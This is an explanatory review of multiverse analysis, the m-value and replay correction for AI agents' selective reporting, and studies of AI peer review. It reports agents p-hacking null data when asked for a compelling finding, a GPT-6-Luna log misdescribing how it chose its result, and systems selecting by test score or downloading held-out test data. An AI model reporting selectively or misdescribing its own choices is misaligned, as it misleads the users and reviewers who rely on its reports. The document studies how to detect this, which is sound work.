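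Options can differ in what they estimate, as with the control for study time, and in how well they measure it. Del Giudice and Gangestad cite a study of teenagers' well-being that used more than 15,000 combinations of items from longer questionnaires. One full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability (the share of the variation in scores that is not noise) of about 0.80, but they estimate only 0.14 for a single item. Options can also differ in precision. In a study of social class and generosity, the exclusion rules cut the sample from 300 to as few as 114, so some paths had a much smaller chance of detecting an effect.

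They sort choices into three types, each with its own remedy. The examples here are from the course study:

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| E, equivalent | Dropping scores beyond 2.5 or 3 standard deviations | Include both options |
| N, not equivalent | Controlling for study time when the question is about the whole benefit | Leave out the worse option |
| U, uncertain | Controlling for motivation halfway through, which the course may have changed | Run a separate multiverse for each assumption |

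To show the difference this makes, Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation increases depression, with a true standardized effect of 0.20. They first mechanically combined 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 outlier rules, which gave 1,216 paths. The median effect was 0.01, and the estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25. Only 27% were significant, and some of those were negative. Most readers would conclude there was no reliable effect.

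The main problem was controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation must be tired for some other reason, which is often depression. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression, which cancels out the real positive one.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then assessed each choice. They kept two combined measures of inflammation and three outlier rules. They also decided whether to include each control variable except fatigue, which they treated as uncertain because a researcher might reasonably think it causes depression rather than results from it. This gave two multiverses of six paths each. Without controlling for fatigue, all six estimates were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the blood markers measure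 inflammation imperfectly. When fatigue was controlled for, the estimates were between −0.04 and 0.01 and none was significant.

A researcher who didn't know how the data had been simulated still couldn't tell which of the two was right, because both causal theories fit the data equally well. But the disagreement would now be about whether fatigue causes depression, which further research could settle. The plot of all 1,216 paths showed that fatigue mattered, but not whether to control for it.

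Assigning the types is difficult. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common in social science, which would mean many separate multiverses. They also worry that researchers could decide what counts as equivalent after seeing which options support their conclusion. Even honest researchers can choose different sets of analyses. One team used specification curves to conclude that any link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Another team ran its own specification curves on the same datasets and found a substantial negative link for girls who use social media.

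*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a way to make the selection depend less on one person's judgment, which is to have many people independently judge which paths belong in the set. A simpler safeguard is to record the type of each choice, with a reason, before running anything. An AI agent can draft this list, but a person who knows the field should check the entries marked "equivalent", because wrongly marking a choice this way puts bad paths into the multiverse.

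### Choices that a fixed list misses

An AI agent can write the loop, run hundreds of analyses and draw the plot in minutes, and many agents working separately can suggest options that one analyst would not have thought of. Working out which choices all those analyses made is now harder than running them.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that finds competing choices in analysis scripts. Language models first pick out the passages in each script that contain a decision and link those decisions to the written report. They then merge different descriptions of the same action into one option. Finally, they group competing options into a "fork". Two options belong to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in a single script. The system refers doubtful cases to a person, along with the relevant lines of code.

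Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses of soccer red cards that Bertran and colleagues had collected, together with 19 analyses by human teams. They found 777 options in 317 forks. Most forks were rare, but 17 were both common (at least a quarter of the analyses reached them) and contested.

Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of 21 categories, but 33% of the 1,120 extracted decisions did not fit any of them. Balaji and colleagues also compared their forks with a shorter list of 11 decision points from the same project. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of that list, but 60% of the decision points that analyses most often reached were not on it. A multiverse built from the short list would have left out many common choices, and its results would probably have looked more stable than they should.

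A reviewer who wants a complete list of the choices in an analysis has to start from the code, because the written report omits many of them. Balaji and colleagues estimate that the text alone reveals about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones.

How an analysis estimated standard errors accounted for about 11% of the variation in verdicts, nearly three times as much as any other choice. This makes it risky to treat the agents' analyses as a ready-made multiverse. The data contain repeated observations of the same players and referees, so some of the agents' standard errors may have been wrong, as in the school study.

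The 11% is also only an association, because agents that chose one kind of standard error may have made other choices differently too. A planned multiverse can separate the effects of these choices by changing one at a time, so it makes sense to use ForkSCOPE to find the choices, have a person decide which options are defensible, and then run every combination. ForkSCOPE's output is meant to work with existing multiverse software.

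Charting the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each. Repeated runs on identical input found between about 281 and 317 forks, so the total of 317 is imprecise. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one build appeared again in a second. Balaji and colleagues have tried the system on only one research question.

### What people do with alternative paths

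A complete multiverse helps little if the reader is overwhelmed or ignores it. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to alternative analyses. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, they saw a single AI-generated analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest estimate. For the other, they saw either three or nine analyses, arranged as a specification curve. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

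The researchers measured how far participants moved toward an extreme result. For example, if someone expects an effect of 0, sees an estimate of 10 and then settles on 6, the estimate has a weight of 0.6. Showing several paths lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, and participants' final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine analyses.

However, the range of values participants considered plausible barely widened, even though the estimates they saw ranged from negative to positive. Many seem to have treated the middle of the curve as the answer, which is risky when the paths estimate different things. In the course example, this would give an answer of about 3.6 points.

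The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary use, because an agent's single result will usually be less extreme than the ones in the study. Still, participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. Only six named a specific control variable or model to try when asked what they would do next. This is good evidence that we shouldn't rely on users to question an agent's choices unprompted.

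Reading several paths took over two minutes longer and felt harder. Nine paths reduced the influence of extreme results only slightly more than three did, and the difference was uncertain. An agent's summary could therefore show the lowest, median and highest estimates with the choices behind each, and leave the full plot for anyone checking the work. If the agent recommends one result, that result's position on the curve also matters, because a result near either end may have been selected for its size. The m-value is meant to measure this kind of selection.

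### Errors that every path shares

A multiverse can show that a result is fragile, but a stable result can still be wrong, because the paths vary only the choices on the list. Suppose the file from the course trial leaves out everyone who quit the course before the exam. Most of them were struggling, so the people who remain in the course group would have scored well anyway. The 24 paths that estimate the whole benefit will agree closely, but all of them will overstate it.

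The shuffling test won't reveal this error, because shuffling the labels among the people still in the file spreads the stronger students evenly over both groups. The difference between the original groups will then look even more convincing by comparison.

Adding more agents may not help either. ForkSCOPE identifies contested choices from differences between analyses, so it will miss a mistake that every agent makes. Leaving out 184 eyes in run after run of the eye study was a mistake of this kind. The reviewer of the course trial could find the missing people without a multiverse, using one line of code to compare the number assigned to each group with the number in the file.

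## Estimating how strongly a reported result was selected

When an agent recommends one result out of many, the reader needs to know whether it chose that result for its size or its p-value. This is nearly impossible to establish with a human analyst. But an AI agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, so anyone with the same model, prompt and data can rerun it many times.

Two methods from 2026 rely on this. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* keeps the data fixed and introduces the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the results of the analyses that agents run on those data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) instead keeps the analysis fixed and reruns the agent on different parts of the data, to measure how much more often the agent chooses that analysis when the p-value is small.

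### The m-value

Suppose a report gives a z-score of 3.1, and agents have run 200 defensible analyses of the same data. Six of the 200 have a z-score of 3.1 or more, which is 3%. Doubling this share to count both directions, as in a two-sided p-value, gives an m-value of 0.06. If t is the reported result and T is the result of a randomly drawn analysis path, then

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

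If a share s of K independent paths are in the smaller tail, the standard error of m is 2√(s(1 − s)/K). With s = 0.03 and K = 200, this is about 0.024. An exact 95% interval for m runs from about 0.02 to 0.13, so 200 paths are too few to tell whether m is below 0.05.

The real uncertainty is usually larger, because paths from the same run resemble one another. If the 200 paths came from 20 runs of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within runs, the variance would be 3.7 times as large as for independent paths (the design effect), and the standard error would be about 0.046. The study therefore calculated its uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

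If someone picked a path at random from the same set, m would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time. A small m therefore suggests that the reported analysis is not typical. It doesn't show that the analysis is wrong, because the best analysis may be one that few analysts think of.

### Agentic Bootstrap and the human teams

Analysts seldom record the analyses they try and discard, so researchers used to have no practical way to calculate such a number. Agentic Bootstrap collects analysis paths from AI agents that log everything they try. A language model first writes short descriptions of researchers who favor a position, oppose it or have no stated view. Several agents then analyze the data under each description, and an AI reviewer discards the analyses with major errors. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced over 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of the analyses passed review.

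The middle 95% of the z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a significantly positive one. The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval.

The study then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random draws. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. This is the fairest comparison because significant results are more likely to be in a tail anyway.

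The study treats this excess as a sign of selective reporting. But it could also arise if human teams used methods that agents seldom try, and about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used.

### When the agents share training and habits

An m-value depends on which paths the agents run. Suppose 30% of competent human analysts would remove outliers, and doing so gives the largest effects. If agents remove outliers only 1% of the time, a report that does so will have an m-value of about 0.02 relative to the agents but 0.60 relative to the humans. The lower value would make the result look selected even if the report's author had selected nothing. This is a realistic worry because GPT-5.2 rarely removed outliers in the experiment on stock index futures.

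Agents may also have seen the published answer in training. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) warns that its models' training data probably include most of the papers it reanalyzed, and that it had no test to distinguish recall from independent analysis. Agents that have memorized a famous analysis may run it more often, which would make the published result look more typical than it is.

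Some evidence is more encouraging. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a pilot study, found that agents disagreed with each other about as much as human teams did, and that AI peer review barely changed the disagreement. However, two groups can disagree among themselves equally and still make quite different choices.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* also recalculated the human teams' m-values using Codex with GPT-5.4, and the new values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the old ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only part of a report that affects its m-value is the z-score. Two sets of agents whose results had the same symmetric shape and the same median would produce identical rankings of the reports, even if one set's results were twice as spread out.

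The two sets also agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the reports. This is better evidence, because it depends on the spread, and if each set had put m below 0.05 for a random 13.5% of reports, they would have agreed on only 77%. But both models had the same instructions, which listed seven kinds of choice to vary, such as the outcome and the control variables. Fixed lists can miss many real choices, as Balaji and colleagues found with the soccer data.

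Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding agents with an extreme belief could make an extreme report look ordinary, even if the report and data stayed the same. They also repeated the experiment with opposing beliefs about immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again gave opposing results, with a gap of 4.5 in the average z-score. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, the gap was under 0.5 and in the opposite direction to the beliefs. Assigning beliefs may therefore not make newer agents explore a wider range of analyses, which was its purpose.

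For that replication, Gunsilius and colleagues had to rebuild the data because the file distributed with the original study matched some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect the error arose in the distributed file and not in the original analysis, because both versions of the data gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An m-value of 0.03 is best read as meaning that few analyses give such an extreme result with the particular models, prompts and reviewers used. Anyone who reports an m-value should also specify these.

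### Deriving the replay correction

The replay correction requires only an estimate of how an analysis's result affects whether the agent chooses it, not a representative set of alternative analyses.

Call the reported analysis q, and its p-value P. Suppose q is a valid test, so that if there is no effect, P is at or below any value u in a share u of datasets. An agent that looks at the data first will report q for only some datasets, so the reader needs to know how P is distributed among those. By Bayes' rule,

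Pr(P ≤ u | agent chooses q) = Pr(P ≤ u) × Pr(agent chooses q | P ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q) = u × λ

The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the agent chooses q when q's p-value is u or less, divided by the rate at which it chooses q overall. If u is set to the reported p-value, p, the corrected p-value is λ × p.

Suppose p is 0.03 and λ is 2.42. Out of 10,000 datasets with no effect, 300 will have a p-value of 0.03 or less. If the agent chooses q for 10% of all the datasets but 24.2% of those 300, it will report q 1,000 times, and about 73 of those reports will have a p-value of 0.03 or less. That is 7.3% of the reports, so the corrected value is 0.073. If the agent's choice didn't depend on the result, λ would be 1 and the corrected value would also be 0.03.

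Nobody has 10,000 fresh datasets, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples of the real one. They run the agent's saved code on each subsample and sort the subsamples into a favorable group, where the p-value is no larger than the reported one, and an unfavorable group. They then rerun the agent with its original prompt on subsamples from each group and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so at a rate of a in the favorable group and b in the other,

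corrected p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

They draw subsamples without replacement, because an agent might notice duplicated rows and behave differently. If the data come in groups, such as countries, each subsample includes or leaves out whole groups. After each run, the agent describes its statistical model and null hypothesis and judges whether they match the original ones, ignoring differences in code or wording.

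### Significant findings where no effects exist

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a program to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the program, and nine outcomes measured at two times. The program had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study and encouraged it to explore the data.

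| Agent | Reports whose main finding had p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Agents can get such results without using a faulty test, because nine outcomes measured at two times give 18 chances of a false positive, and every subgroup adds more. Gunsilius and colleagues also ran programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials on fresh data that contained no effect. Those programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. But the prompt invited selection, so the percentages in the table don't show what agents do when a user asks for one specified test.

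With 640 reruns per analysis, the replay correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% (5 of 99 usable trials), though the true corrected rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. On data from three published studies, with the treatment labels shuffled or a treatment invented, the correction cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%.

The correction is often large. The median λ was 19 in the simulated trials where the researchers could estimate it, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. In 19 of the 99 trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the researchers could not estimate λ and treated the finding as non-significant.

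It also misses real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials, but the corrected findings were significant in only 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Someone who already knows which outcome matters would do better to choose the test in advance.

### Immigration and the minimum wage

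In their first application to real data, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyze the immigration data for a team that favored more open immigration. They told it to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare, and all six estimates were negative. It led with support for helping the unemployed, because that had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. In its log, it described the other regressions as a check of breadth that would not influence its choice.

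The reruns contradict that description. The agent chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 favorable subsamples but only 32 of 500 unfavorable ones. This gave a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The p-value's one-sided 95% upper bound was also below 0.05, so the finding remained significant.

The same analysis had an m-value of 0.23, because about 12% of 811 analyses by agents with various political instructions had a z-score at least as negative. The finding was therefore typical of what these agents produced, even though the agent had looked at the results before choosing which outcome to report.

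The second application used data that David Card and Alan Krueger published in 1994 on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighboring Pennsylvania, which had not. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had added about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose this analysis for 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so λ was 1.72. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper bound was 0.052, so the result no longer passed the researchers' more cautious test.

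Methodological review would not have revealed this selection. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed the analyses from the reruns and found no major error in 98.5% of them.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, which gives a λ of 1.00. It had looked at about 30 results but did not lead with the most striking one. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its reruns, so it may have been following the published study. But λ was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials with no effects, so a λ measured on one task does not reliably indicate how strongly the model selects results on another.

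### When agents correct their own p-values

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant main findings, and the other three agents corrected at least 96%. But none returned the corrected p-value as the result for its main finding. The opening of the written report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of those findings.

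Putting the corrected p-value first would not solve the problem, because agents correct for the tests they happened to run. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Its guarantee holds only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might report.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a similar correction, Holm's, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. In at least a quarter of the reruns, it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the list was too short for the correction to guarantee anything. Even so, Holm's correction made the finding look worthless, while the replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

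Even with a complete list of the tests, correcting for their number gives a different guarantee from the replay correction. Suppose an agent reports test A unless test B has a p-value of 0.01 or less, in which case it reports B. Doubling every p-value keeps the overall rate of false findings below 5%. But if there are no effects, every report of B is a false finding, and its doubled p-value is at most 0.02, which is still significant. For a p-value of 0.01 from test B, λ is 1/0.01 = 100, so the replay correction raises the p-value to 1. The overall guarantee might be enough for a journal that receives thousands of reports, but it doesn't help someone judging a single report of B.

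Correcting for a long list can also hide real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time, and 30 of the findings remained significant under its own corrections. With a correction for how it selected that analysis, 39 remained significant. But the researchers calculated that correction from fresh simulated trials, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

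### Choosing between the methods

| | m-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed | The data | The analysis, agent and prompt |
| Varied | The analysis path | The data |
| Result | How unusual the finding is among the agents' analyses | A corrected p-value |
| Works for human analysts | Yes | No |
| Agent runs | 60 for all 897 human analyses | 240 to 3,000 per finding |
| Main assumption | The agents' paths represent the defensible ones | The agent selects similarly on smaller datasets |

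For a published paper by human authors, only the m-value is available. It is also cheaper, because one set of runs can be used for every report on the same question. At $1.68 per run, as in the immigration study, 1,000 reruns for a single finding would cost $1,680.

If the reviewer can rerun the agent that produced a finding, the replay correction is more useful, because it addresses whether chance could explain the result. It works best with a fairly narrow prompt, since an agent given a very open one may almost never choose the same analysis twice.

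The assumption about smaller datasets is hard to check. In the immigration application, each subsample had 16 countries instead of 46. An effect that the agent notices in 46 countries may not be noticeable in 16, so the agent may choose differently, and more reruns won't correct for that.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on selection rules they had written themselves. Under one rule, GPT-6-Luna had to report a named analysis if its result was negative and significant, and the most negative alternative otherwise. The replay correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.37. Applying the rule by computer to 20,000 subsamples gave 0.35. The similar results show that a few hundred reruns can be enough, but both figures come from subsamples, so they may not apply to the full dataset.

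### Invalid tests and revised prompts

Both methods assume that each analysis is valid on its own. In the school study, an agent that always uses the ordinary t-test, which has a 42% false-positive rate there, will choose it for every subsample, so λ will be 1 and the p-value won't change. If the other agents make the same mistake, their results will be similar and the m-value will look ordinary too. The reviewer in Agentic Bootstrap could remove such analyses, but only by noticing that the pupils came from 20 schools. It makes sense to check the statistical test and run it on null data before using either method.

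The replay correction also doesn't account for what people do between runs. Suppose someone asks an agent about the minimum wage and gets no significant result for workers in general. They add "focus on teenagers" to the prompt, and the next run gives a p-value of 0.01. An agent rerun with the second prompt will study teenagers every time, so λ may well be 1, even though the person chose teenagers after seeing the first result. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the prompt doesn't depend on the data.

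An m-value could reveal the selection, but only if the comparison agents received the original, broader question. People who use agents should therefore save every prompt and every run, including abandoned ones, so a reviewer can find the original question.

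## Dividing the review between AI and human reviewers

Along with the saved prompts and runs, the person responsible should give the reviewer the written question, the data, an account of who collected them and how, the code, the logs, and the analyses that the agent tried and rejected. A finished report leaves most of this out, and so did the summaries that the reviewers of the immigration analyses received.

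### What logs and code reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the extra material helps. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up as papers. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and using test scores to choose which result to report. The last is a methodological error because a test score shows how well a model will do on new data only if nobody used that score to choose the model.

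To test for it, the researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Both systems usually chose the best one. Then they reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. If a paper describes only the chosen project, readers can't tell how the system chose it.

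For each fault, Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to judge each one. They had to plant some of the faults by hand. The table shows the percentage of projects in which the model reported the fault:

| Fault | Paper only: fault present | Paper only: fault absent | With logs and code: fault present | With logs and code: fault absent |
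|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Leaked test data | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Misused metrics | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Selection by test score | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| All four | 47 | 44 | 78 | 30 |

The model's accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, with the paper alone to 74% with the logs and code. Accuracy improved for selection by test score because the logs contain the results that the paper left out. But false alarms were still common. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a fault, the model would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 270 others, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

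Newer models do much better on an easier task. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe an AI research system that records every step in linked checkpoints. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, falsified 25, and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.97 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report. The organization of the record also mattered. Every auditor of another system's logs missed that the report had dropped a warning about reusing validation data, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

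Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and only 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the full record and an AI agent to search it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The study can't separate the value of the record from that of the agent, and eight people is a very small sample. The planted errors also misreported what the system had done, so finding them required comparing the paper with the record rather than judging the method. But in the same project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, a real fault that nobody had planted.

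People can do this kind of comparison too. For *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked each claim in AI-generated papers against the code, logs and raw outputs. They found numbers they couldn't trace to a source and code that didn't match the paper. Someone reading only the paper would probably have missed these problems.

### Errors planted in published papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including statistical mistakes, poor measures and unsupported causal claims. The best of eleven AI systems, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93.

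The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. No system flagged that the researchers might have measured something else, although leaving measures out of a report is an easy way to hide that a result was selected.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. The study also doesn't break down the errors it caught by type, so the 71% is not a detection rate for methodological errors alone.

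Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, then tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical. The table shows the average percentage of errors found, leaving out two weak systems that found almost nothing:

| Type of error (number planted) | Astrophysics: subtle | Astrophysics: clear | Astrophysics: blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Machine learning: clear | Machine learning: blatant |
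|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (90) | 8.7 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Numbers (90) | 53.6 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics (87) | 47.3 | 40.4 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| General (90) | 53.5 | 41.0 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 80.7 |

The systems found the "subtle" general errors, which were mostly things like typos, more easily than the "clear" ones, such as a mention of checks that appear nowhere in the paper.

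Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 found 61% and 81% with long instructions, and 69% and 76% with shorter ones, so the size of Skepthical's advantage in astrophysics depends on GPT-5.5's prompt.

A panel made up mostly of language models judged Skepthical's comments on copies without planted errors. It found 2.8% of the comments clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The rate was below 10% for most other systems. Comments about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning for the leading systems combined.

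We can learn little about methodological errors from these results, because none of the 33 kinds of planted error was an unsuitable test or model. Nearly all were inconsistencies, misquotations or wrong formulas. The closest was a conclusion stretched far beyond the data, one of three kinds in a group of 30 errors. At least 327 of the 357 errors therefore do not directly test whether AI reviewers can recognize a bad analysis. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out flaws such as missing controls and inadequate experiments, because these are hard to score objectively.

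Real errors would be a better test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model tested in 2025 found more than about 21% of the errors, but those models are now out of date.

### Reviews of real analyses

The Michigan study in which an AI reviewer caught the 365-day setting is more useful here, because the reviewers had the complete analyses and code. Lee and colleagues used 72 projects from a graduate time series course. The students had modeled processes that can't be observed directly, such as the spread of a disease. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their comments. Four AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects.

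On average, each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the problems that people had raised. But the agents also found serious problems that people had missed, including two in programs that ran without an error message. In one, a disease model, the number of people losing immunity depended on how many were infected, when it should have depended on how many had recovered. In the other, the students added immigration to their model but never rebuilt it, so they almost certainly compared the original model with itself.

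Those were implementation errors, but the agents caught methodological ones too. All four objected to how one project calculated confidence intervals, which was from the best results of a general search. The correct method fixes one parameter at a time and finds the best values of all the others. Lee and colleagues agreed that this was an error but thought the agents exaggerated its importance.

People were better at working out what a result meant and whether the model suited the question. For example, they recognized that a flat likelihood curve meant the data contained little information about a parameter, while the agents mostly checked whether the curve had been computed properly. They also saw that an epidemic with several waves needed a different model, not more tuning of the old one. Lee and colleagues sorted the 271 problems that people raised and all four agents missed:

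| Kind of problem | Share |
|---|---|
| The argument, including whether the model suited the question | 29% |
| Interpretation of results | 28% |
| Figures, tables and presentation | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 6% |

Giving agents a checklist of good practice changed what they found, but hardly changed how much their findings overlapped with those of human reviewers. Agents with the checklist more often noticed that a project had no simpler model for comparison. The agent without one found more coding bugs and was the only reviewer to catch the immigration mistake. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics from 29% to 61%, but the instructions described the types of error the researchers had planted. It therefore makes sense to run an AI review both with and without a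 checklist.

The human reviewers in Michigan were students, and nobody verified most of the problems that only the agents raised. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 expert scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence.

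| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. The limit may have made the AI reviewers look better, because they had to leave out their weaker points. Still, about a quarter of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct.

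The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for statistical rigor and for reading the code. Their most common complaint was that the AI lacked knowledge of the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing details that teams at CERN usually keep internal. The scientists also often complained that the AI called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

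Together with Litvak's results, this suggests that AI reviewers overlook real omissions and report false ones. A person should check for missing information, using a list of what the analysis ought to contain.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Approval of an analysis by three AI reviewers is much less reassuring than approval by three independent experts. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Some of this overlap is harmless, because two good reviewers will often find the same real problem.

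Litvak's results are better evidence of shared blind spots. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, at the rates observed, the chance of an error escaping all of them would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, 7 of the 100 errors escaped all eleven. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

To see how this affects the value of agreement, suppose that 30% of analysts would choose the same unsuitable test, and everyone else would choose the right one. If p is the chance that one analyst is wrong and ρ is the correlation between two analysts' mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

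p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two independent analysts are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 9/58, or about 16%. Two closely related models with a correlation of 0.8 are both wrong 25.8% of the time and both right 65.8% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong 28% of the time, which is only slightly lower than the 30% error rate of one model alone.

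*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes that AI review committees at conferences should not count agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation. Running several different models is still useful for finding possible problems. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, while the best single model found 71. But a person should investigate the possible problems instead of letting the models vote on whether the analysis is sound.

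### Blind reanalysis

In a blind reanalysis, a second analyst receives the question, the data, the data dictionary, and an account of how the researchers collected the data, but neither the original plan nor the code. They choose their own method, write down why, and record a result before seeing the original one. Giving a second agent the plan can show that the plan is incomplete, but not that it is wrong.

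The comparison can point to a methodological error. In the study of 20 schools, the first analyst might compare 1,000 pupils with an ordinary t-test and get a p-value of 0.009, while the second compares the schools' averages, finds the same difference between the teaching methods, and gets a p-value of about 0.3. Since the estimates agree, the p-values must differ because of the standard error, and the analysts will soon discover that only one of them accounted for pupils being grouped in schools.

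The second analyst must not see the original results either. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents with access to the paper sometimes copied its numbers when missing files kept them from reproducing the results. If the second analyst is an AI agent, it should run on a different company's model and have no internet access. For an important result, a person who knows the field is a better choice, provided they choose a method before consulting an agent, because experts tend to adopt their agent's preferences.

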